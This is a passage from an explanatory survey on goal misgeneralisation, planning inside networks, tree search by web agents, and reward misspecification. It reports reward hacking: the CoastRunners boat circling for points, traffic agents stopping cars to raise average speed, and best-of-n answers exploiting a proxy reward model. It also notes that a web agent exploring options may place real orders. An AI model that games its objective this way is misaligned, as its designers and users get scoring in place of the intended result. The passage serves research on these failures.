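A low score after a change could mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or that it has lost its skills. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it follows a simple rule for reacting to the square in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The reward explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation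 quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to know in advance which goals to consider.

### The boat that circled a lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that failed while earning a very high reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress. The researchers assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

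This is an objective error. The boat pursued the reward as written, and a better search would at most have found a circle that scored more points. Training on more varied courses would probably not have helped either, as long as the points came from targets. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agents received little of it once the coin moved. The reward therefore helps to distinguish the two failures. It stays high in an objective error even though the behaviour is wrong, and it falls in goal misgeneralisation even though the agent remains skilful.

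DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide learning, and says it changed the optimal policy. Without discounting, a provably safe bonus would cancel out over a full circle, as it does when the football player lets go of the ball. OpenAI suggested adding a small amount of human feedback or learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. Other researchers have since tested how agents of different ability respond to faulty rewards.

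### A network that improves with time to think

Sokoban takes much more foresight than running right in CoinRun, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban without a model of the game or a search algorithm. The network, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for every square. In its best version, three layers update this memory three times before each move.

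DRC solved 99% of the test levels after a billion training steps. An agent designed to simulate possible futures solved 84% under the same conditions. Its developers had earlier reported 90% with a different set-up.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time. To test the last point, they let the network process the first board several times before it had to move, and it solved considerably more levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured a 4.7% gain from six of these "thinking steps" and attributed much of it to the network no longer placing boxes too early. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, acting without them led it to push the first box onto a target about four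 steps too early, which could block the remaining boxes.

### Reading and changing the plan

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network plans, because a complicated set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush and colleagues, therefore sets three conditions for planning: the agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

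To look for plans, Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information.

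The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network started on an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and built a longer one. The arrows also became more accurate during thinking steps. Early in training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the time the probes could reliably decode its plans.

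A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, then added numbers to the network's memory that marked the short route as "never" and pointed towards the long one. The agent usually took the long route. It did so much less often when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) objected that these levels were too simple, and repeated the test on standard levels that an agent cannot solve greedily. They could still redirect boxes, but the network often did not make pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When they stopped interfering, the network usually returned to a better plan.

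Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then studied DRC without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that many of the 96 grids, called channels, in DRC's memory directly represent moves in one direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right. They identified 59 channels that store routes. Erasing what these channels remembered from earlier steps lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

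The table shows how often each kind of interference changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, simple levels | The agent's route | 90–99% |
| Bush and colleagues, simple levels | A box's route | 56–81% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), hard levels | A box's direction, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), hard levels | The agent's direction, through a probe | 20.7% |
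| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | A box's direction, through channels | 86.3% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | The agent's direction, through channels | 53.2% |

These rates are not strictly comparable. The first study required the agent to solve the whole level by the longer route, and its ranges cover the network's three layers. The other two studies counted a success if the researchers could produce any one of the alternative moves. For a single chosen direction, the 2024 figure for boxes was only 49.3%. The agent's own direction was harder to change, partly because the plan for the boxes determines most of the agent's moves.

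The 2025 study also explains how the routes form. Some of the network's weights start short pieces of route next to boxes and targets, and others extend each piece one square at a time in its direction. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. The weights that extend a route encode where a push will move a box, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

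### Pacing, and the limits of extra time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) argue that training encouraged this, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per step, because it gives the network time to improve its plan. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level. The plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and then improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments in other episodes. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels, although a few circles may still be accidents.

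The network had therefore learned to increase its own computing time, which the designers of a tree search normally set by hand. After the researchers adapted the network to larger boards, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however much time it had. In 2025, they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept long routes stable. The way the network stored plans seems to have been what limited it on the larger levels.

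### Is it a search?

The evidence that DRC stores a plan and acts on it is strong. It is less clear that the network evaluates alternatives, Bush and colleagues' second condition, because their evidence for this is mostly examples in which the plan improved.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search in this sense. They found no number inside the network that represented the value of each plan. The benefit of thinking steps was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

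The 2025 study goes further, treating the strength of a route as a kind of value and presenting DRC as an example of a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Some researchers worry about such systems because the internal goal could differ from the one in training. In DRC the goals do differ, though harmlessly. The training reward penalises every step, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. The network prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes. This is closer to choosing the route that connects first than to comparing the routes' values, so whether it counts as search depends on the definition.

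DRC may also be an unusually easy case. Its memory has the same layout as the board, so a plan has a natural place to form and researchers know where to look for it. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. An agent with an explicit model is easier to check. For example, the Thinker agent by Chung and colleagues predicts images of future states, so a person can watch a plan before the agent carries it out.

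Reading an agent's plan could reveal a wrong goal before the agent does damage, but only when the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different plans. In an ordinary CoinRun level, where the coin is at the end, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level would plan the same route. Goal misgeneralisation also does not require an internal planner, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate one.

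### How far ahead training has to look

Deep reinforcement learning works well in some environments and fails completely in others. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and the agent has to find it by luck. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that predicts how hard an environment is. They computed every state and transition in 155 deterministic environments, including shortened Atari games.

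In about two-thirds of the environments, it is optimal to take the action that would give the highest average total reward if all later actions were random. PPO was much more likely to succeed in these environments than in the others.

| Is the simple rule optimal? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

The rule fails in the corridor problem with two doors. A robot that enters the second corridor and then picks a door at random averages 0, so the safe 6 looks better. The robot has to consider both steps together to see that "second corridor, left door" gives 10. If the bad door gave +4 instead of −10, the random average would be 7 and the rule would work.

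Laidlaw and colleagues generalise the rule into an algorithm that tries every sequence of *k* actions, follows each with *m* random rollouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. It then repeats this for the next step. With A actions to choose from and T steps per episode, it needs T² × Aᵏ × *m* steps of experience, which one can also write as

$$T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. H can be small even when a reward is far away, as long as random play reaches the reward often enough to show which first action is better.

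In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The formula then gives an estimate of about 180 million steps of experience, compared with more than 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the estimate is more than a hundred times too high, though far more realistic than the worst case.

Across the environments that each method solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual amounts of experience was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The best earlier measure reached 0.69 and 0.58. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each method would find an optimal policy within five million steps. It was worse at predicting how much a shaping reward would speed up learning, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An earlier measure did better for DQN, at 0.70.

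The main results cover only environments that have no randomness and a limited set of actions, and calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment. The measure also does not account for generalisation, the use of what an agent learned in one state to act in similar ones. It estimates how much experience an agent needs to learn the best policy for its training environment, so an agent trained on a game with a short effective horizon can still run past the coin when somebody moves it.

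## Language-model agents that search before acting: web tasks

A language model can serve as an agent's policy. Given a task such as finding the cheapest red car on a classified-ads site, it reads the current page and outputs the next click or the next words to type. Like the CoinRun agents, it can choose each action without comparing alternatives. But it can also propose several actions and judge where each one leads, as AlphaZero's network does in Go, so researchers have built tree searches that use a language model for both.

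### Three ways to plan

The simplest agents plan one step at a time. In a format called ReAct, the language model writes a short piece of reasoning, chooses one action, receives the new page and repeats. It can respond to each new page, but the format has no mechanism for returning to an earlier point after a wrong click.

Other agents write a plan first. In *OpAgent* (2026), one language model splits the task into steps and keeps a to-do list, and a second turns each step into a click at a particular spot on the screen. A third checks screenshots to see whether the click worked. If it didn't, the first model revises the plan. Without this check, the plan would be open-loop and could fail at the first unexpected pop-up.

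The third approach is tree search. Tree of Thoughts, by Yao and colleagues (2023), applies it to written reasoning. The language model generates several next steps for a partial solution, scores them, and continues from the best. On puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 74%. LATS, by Zhou and colleagues, instead uses Monte Carlo Tree Search and includes feedback from outside the model, such as a program's output or a page from a simulated shop.

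An agent that abandons a line of reasoning wastes only computing time, but by the time it decides to backtrack on a website, it may already have changed something.

### Tree search on copies of websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that tree search helps on realistic web tasks, in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. They used two benchmarks that run on private copies of popular kinds of site, such as shops and discussion forums. WebArena has 812 tasks, and VisualWebArena has 910 that also require understanding images. A program checks whether the agent completed each task. Humans complete 78% of the tasks in WebArena and 89% in VisualWebArena.

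The agent starts from its current page and searches as follows:

1. It takes the page with the highest priority from a list of unexplored pages.
2. GPT-4o looks at the task, the screenshots so far and the actions taken. It judges whether the agent has succeeded (1), is on the way to success (0.5) or has failed (0). The agent asks 20 times and averages the answers.
3. If the score is high enough, or the agent has already scored 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page it found.
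4. Otherwise, the agent samples 20 suggestions for the next action and keeps the five most frequent ones.
5. It carries out each of these actions, adds the resulting pages to the list, and returns to step 1. Each new page has its parent's score as its priority until the agent scores it.

If eight of the 20 answers in step 2 are "success", six are "on the way" and six are "failure", the page scores (8 + 6 × 0.5)/20 = 0.55. The search goes at most five actions deep. With five options at each page, the full tree has 3,905 pages after the first, and a budget of 20 covers very little of it. The result therefore depends heavily on good suggestions and scores.

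| Benchmark | Language model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

The agents in the table could take only five actions per task. Without search, raising GPT-4o's limit to 30 actions barely helped on VisualWebArena, where it reached 19.8%. Llama's large gain on that benchmark may be partly due to GPT-4o's better judgement, since GPT-4o did the scoring.

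Koh and colleagues then varied parts of the search on 200 VisualWebArena tasks. The success rate was 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a budget of five pages and 37.0% with 20, so some failures were search failures that a larger budget fixed. Others were evaluation errors. With one judgement per page instead of 20, the rate was 28.5%, and with the benchmark's own checker as the scorer it rose to 43.5%.

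More than half the tasks still failed with the checker. In those tasks, the search never reached a page that counted as success, perhaps because GPT-4o did not suggest the right action or the task needed more than five actions. The checker also gives no credit for partial progress, so a scorer that measured it reliably might do better.

A simpler method, re-ranking, lets the agent make several complete attempts and picks the one with the highest score. This levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search did better because it can drop a bad attempt early and use the budget elsewhere, but a budget of 20 can require up to 20 times as many calls to the language model as an agent without search needs.

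Even in 2024, other methods improved web agents more than search did. AgentOccam-Judge, which presents web pages to the language model in a more suitable form, had reached 45.7% on WebArena without tree search. Koh and colleagues point out that the two improvements can be combined, but the gain from search on a weak agent does not reliably predict the gain on a strong one.

### Actions that cannot be undone

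The web agent explores an action by taking it, whereas a chess program explores a move by changing a board in its memory. This removes model error, because the agent sees the real result and does not have to predict it. But it also means the agent cannot consider an action without doing it. If one of the five suggestions is to click "Place order", the search evaluates that suggestion by placing the order.

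Returning to an earlier page is also slow. The browser's back button may lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so the agent resets the whole website and repeats every action that led to that page. This is possible on a copy of a shop that researchers control, but an agent can't reset a real shop's website.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that handles actions that can't be undone separately from other actions. Before clicking, the agent uses simple rules to guess whether an action could make a permanent change. Most buttons count as risky, while links and buttons labelled "search" or "back" do not. The search tries safe actions first and puts off risky ones. After each action, the agent examines the browser's requests to the server. A request that only fetches data is harmless, but one that submits or deletes data has probably changed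 something. In that case, the agent discards all earlier pages and starts a new search tree from the current one.

The first check flags more actions than it needs to, since only about 37% of those it flagged changed anything. The second check keeps the search from returning to a page that no longer exists, but it comes too late to prevent an action such as placing an order. The rules could also fail on an unusual website, such as one where clicking a link deletes a file.

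To go back, the agent opens the nearest page it can reach by URL and repeats only the remaining actions. It does this in a second browser tab and compares each page with what it saw before. If anything differs, it abandons the attempt and leaves the first tab unchanged. On a site that changes constantly, every attempt may fail, and the agent then has to work step by step.

WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 19.2% for the earlier tree search. But little of this difference comes from the search. Dihan and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time on 155 tasks:

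| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Step by step | 74 |
| With better and more varied suggestions, no tree search | 85 |
| With basic tree search added | 80 |
| With all the safeguards and selection rules | 93 |

Filtering out impossible actions and varying the suggested ones let the agent complete 11 more tasks before tree search was added. Adding basic tree search then reduced the total by five, but the complete version finished eight more tasks than the agent without search. Differences this small could partly be luck, but they fit the idea that search on a website helps only if the agent can go back reliably and choose well among its options.

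Agents can also predict the result of an action before taking it. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2025), Gu and colleagues have a language model describe what each candidate action would probably do. The agent scores these descriptions and takes only the best action. Gu and colleagues report results close to tree search's on VisualWebArena in much less time, and the method also works on live websites. InferAct, which Dihan and colleagues describe, similarly simulates actions with a second language model and warns the user before a risky one.

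Simulating actions reintroduces model error. A language model trained on many online shops can predict that "Add to basket" leads to a basket, but it can't determine whether this shop has the item in stock, or whether "Continue" shows a summary or charges the card. As with MuZero, such errors matter more the further ahead the agent simulates. Where actions are easy to reverse, as in editing a program or a spreadsheet, the agent can avoid these errors by taking the actions instead of simulating them.

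### How accurate the scorer must be

In the search by Koh and colleagues, GPT-4o both suggests actions and scores the results. If it mistakes an orange car in a photo for a red one, it will probably suggest the car's listing and then score it as a success. Averaging 20 answers reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that GPT-4o makes every time.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much such errors matter. A small language model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote candidate SQL database queries and short programs to solve school maths problems. At first, the researchers scored these candidates using the known correct answers and inverted a random share of the scores to set the scorer's accuracy. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than re-ranking. It improved sharply at 90% and only then began to beat re-ranking.

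Tree search is more sensitive to scorer errors than re-ranking, which relies on one judgement of finished answers, because it also has to judge unfinished ones. If a search needs five correct judgements in a row and can't recover from an error, a scorer that is right 80% of the time will get through all five roughly 33% of the time. With a scorer that is right 90% of the time, this rises to about 59%.

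Real language models mostly fell short of 90% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct one of two queries about 76% of the time, although it reached 94% in maths. On one set of database questions, tree search with GPT-3.5 as the scorer solved 56.2%, while CodeLlama solved 62.3% by writing a single answer.

Letting the scorer see what happened when each query ran raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on those questions from 67% to 90%. The success rate rose to 66.0% for tree search and 67.0% for re-ranking. Re-ranking was also much faster, taking 18 seconds per question on a harder set, compared with 263 seconds for tree search.

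Chen and colleagues also examined cases from both sets where their best re-ranking agent was right and tree search was wrong. In 29 of these 52 cases, the scorer scored a wrong query higher than a correct one, which is an evaluation error. In the other 23, the search ended before it found a correct query. A larger search budget could fix some of those 23, but it would also give the scorer more wrong queries to overrate.

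The 90% threshold may not apply to web tasks, where tree search beat re-ranking even with a scorer that clearly made mistakes. The threshold also comes from 2023 language models, and newer ones are probably better judges. Outside evidence will probably remain useful, although websites provide less of it than databases do. A query that fails to run is certainly wrong, but a website can respond normally when an agent clicks the wrong button.

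### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek tried to use Monte Carlo Tree Search to train a language model to reason, much as AlphaZero uses it to improve at Go. It split answers into smaller parts and searched through possible continuations, guided by a trained value network. Its January 2025 paper on the language model R1 lists this among the approaches that failed.

The developers' first problem was the number of options at each step. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. They limited how far the search could branch at each point, but it then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The second problem was that it was hard to train a value network to judge unfinished answers accurately. Without one, the language model did not keep improving from round to round. The developers thought search could still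 help a trained language model answer questions if paired with a good value network.

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It had the language model write out long reasoning and used reinforcement learning to reward it mainly for a correct final answer, which a program can check in maths and coding. The answers grew longer during training, and the model began to check its own steps and try other approaches. The success rate of an early version, R1-Zero, on a 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

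Long reasoning of this kind does part of what a tree search does. The language model can consider an option, reject it and return to an earlier idea within one text, without a separate scorer. As with the Sokoban network, this behaviour came from training, and nobody programmed a search. But the model isn't guaranteed to consider every serious alternative, and an early mistake stays in the text, where it can influence everything after it. DeepSeek's failed attempt at tree search is also only one company's result, and it doesn't prove that the method can't work for language models.

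### Current results on web tasks

Agents now score much higher than they did in 2024. In February 2026, *OpAgent* reported 71.6% on WebArena, though with tips that people had written for each website. On VisualWebArena, *WebChallenger* (2026) lists 52.9% for WALT, which uses GPT-5. This is about twice the score of the original tree search.

WebArena can't measure much further progress. *WebChoreArena* (2025) found faulty task descriptions or faulty checks in 134 of 684 tasks, which limits scores to around 80%. An audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 21.7% of the WebArena failures it examined were acceptable solutions that the checker had rejected, so some apparent planning failures are errors in the test.

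*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder successor with 300 tasks on 20 websites. Some tasks involve audio or video. Each task starts from a fresh copy of the sites and allows 50 browser actions. GenericAgent in the table is a ReAct agent, while the others are coding agents with tools for controlling a browser.

| Agent and language model | All tasks | One website | Several websites | Cost of all 300 tasks |
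|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% | $166 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% | $386 |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% | $340 |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 32.8% | 9.4% | about $800 |

All of these agents reason at length before they act, and Kerboua and colleagues describe no tree search in any of them. The software around the language model seems to matter a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3% of tasks when run in GenericAgent and 48.0% when run in OpenCode, although the two setups also had different tools for audio and video.

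Developers might avoid tree search because of its cost. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol cost about 55 cents per task, so a search that made 20 times as many calls of the same size would cost about $11. That might be worthwhile for a valuable task, but the agent would still have to explore alternatives without placing a real order for each one.

### Formal planning problems

Web tasks test reading, clicking and planning together. To test planning alone, researchers use problems written in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. In a typical problem, the task is to find a sequence of truck journeys that delivers every package. Special-purpose planners have solved such problems by search for decades, and a program can check any proposed plan exactly.

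Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has argued that language models can't reliably plan on their own. In tests that he and his colleagues published from 2022 onwards, language models often failed at rearranging a handful of blocks, and did much worse when random words replaced names such as "stack". He concluded that they were producing text that looked like a plan without working out whether each action was possible. He recommended using them to suggest plans for a separate program to check. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) summarises later studies, which found that language models were also bad at correcting their own plans and that writing out their reasoning helped only a little.

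That was a fair description of language models at the time, but the best ones have since improved greatly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems of eight types, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. They later added results for language models released in 2026. The language models had no tools and had to write out the whole plan. The comparison included LAMA, a widely used planner, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of a 2023 planning competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

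| Planner or language model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Every language model still solved fewer problems when the names were random, which supports part of Kambhampati's argument, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the eight problem types despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. This doesn't seem to explain its small drop, since it solved seven fewer problems in those four types and seven fewer in the other four.

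Results differed widely between problem types, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one type, while LAMA solved 15. In Sokoban, however, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Language models did best on problems where the same pattern of actions repeats. In the blocks problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This method always works and requires little comparison of alternatives, so a long correct plan doesn't necessarily mean the model searched deeply.

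Specialised planners also have important advantages. They usually need only seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A language model may write an invalid plan, so somebody has to check its plans. Any valid plan counted as a solution to these problems, but Corrêa and colleagues say specialised planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

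## Experiments on whether stronger optimisation worsens behaviour

In a formal planning problem the goal is exact, so a planner that solves more problems is better. When the objective is flawed, a better planner could make unintended behaviour rarer, because it misses fewer good options, or more common, because it finds more ways to score highly without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a weak agent might never have found the lagoon in CoastRunners.

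Both effects can occur in the same agent. Suppose a robot's objective rewards speed and ignores the shelves. A clumsy planner knocks over a shelf by accident on 10% of its trips. A better planner steers well enough to cut this to 1%, until it finds that the quickest route is through the shelf and takes that route every time.

Researchers test which effect is larger by strengthening the optimisation and scoring the result by a better objective that the agent was not trained on. Most of these experiments strengthen optimisation during training rather than the search at decision time.

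### Larger networks and flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on a flawed "proxy" reward and evaluated them by a "true" reward in four simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few automated cars among human drivers. In the epidemic simulation, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the diabetes simulation, it chooses a patient's insulin dose every five minutes, and in the Atari game Riverraid it flies a plane.

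Some of the nine proxy rewards gave the right quantities the wrong weights. Others substituted a different quantity, such as average speed for commute time, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. The table shows how the true reward changed as the agents' neural networks grew by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
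|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
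| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing in the epidemic, which gave the agent better information about infections, lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training in Riverraid raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one, even with a proxy listed in the table as harmless.

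The clearest sudden change happened where a side road joins a highway. Agents with small networks merged their cars, slowing the other traffic a little, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road for good. An example with invented numbers shows how stopping can increase the reward. Suppose ten cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other ten drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the stopped car is stuck for ten minutes. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.7 metres per second, but the average travel time also rises, from 50 to 91 seconds.

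This is an error in the objective, and an engineer would have had no warning of it from the results for small networks. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from weaker agents is not enough to catch such failures.

The diabetes case uses real prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Treatment by an agent that gave 20 extra units a day would cost about $2,300 more a year, so the agent would have to prevent nearly two visits a year to save money. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

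Whether this counts as worse behaviour depends on the patient, since many people would pay more to be safer. The epidemic case is also debatable, because the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell only because the public might resent restrictions before there are visible signs of infection. The blocked side road is better evidence, because hardly anyone would want that result.

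A flawed reward can also be harmless. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game. But harmless flaws are hard to identify in advance. In most of the environments, the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, even when the agent exploited the difference between them.

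The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, where guessing would give 50%. Each of the three detectors scored at least 81% on at least one task and below 60% on another. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

### Picking the best of n answers

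The agents in these experiments act without an explicit search, so the results concern training. Re-ranking is a simple search that generates *n* complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The search budget is *n*, and the evaluator is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search grows. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

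They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the best of *n* answers, the divergence from the starting policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.4 for *n* = 10, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

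$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall, but the reinforcement learning curve bends down more slowly because ln *d* grows more slowly than *d*. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for choosing the best of *n* answers peaks at 1 when *n* is about 150. It falls to 0.66 when *n* is 60,000, although the winning answer's proxy score keeps rising.

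Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

They also give an example of the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Number of answers | Winning answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
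| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A search through ten answers selected the right one, but a larger search selected nonsense instead. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer. The experiment therefore measures how far two reward models diverge as optimisation gets stronger, and people might disagree with both.

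Judged by the gold score, this is an evaluation error. The optimiser's curse can't fully explain it, because with ordinary noise the chosen answer's true quality still improves with more search. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

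### Why equal distance is not equal optimisation

At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, reinforcement learning has improved answers less than choosing the best of *n*, and it has also over-optimised less. Choosing the best of *n* only selects among answers the starting policy already produces, and the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, with each update building on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

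Some of that distance has no effect on quality. If a policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and training makes it do so every time, that change alone adds a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. This is as much as choosing the best of about 270 answers, even if the word doesn't affect the reward model's score. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

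Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation, and a larger policy did not increase it. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This seems to conflict with the traffic results, but a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence. A network that writes single answers may also gain less from extra size than one that has to discover a new driving strategy.

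### Later measurements

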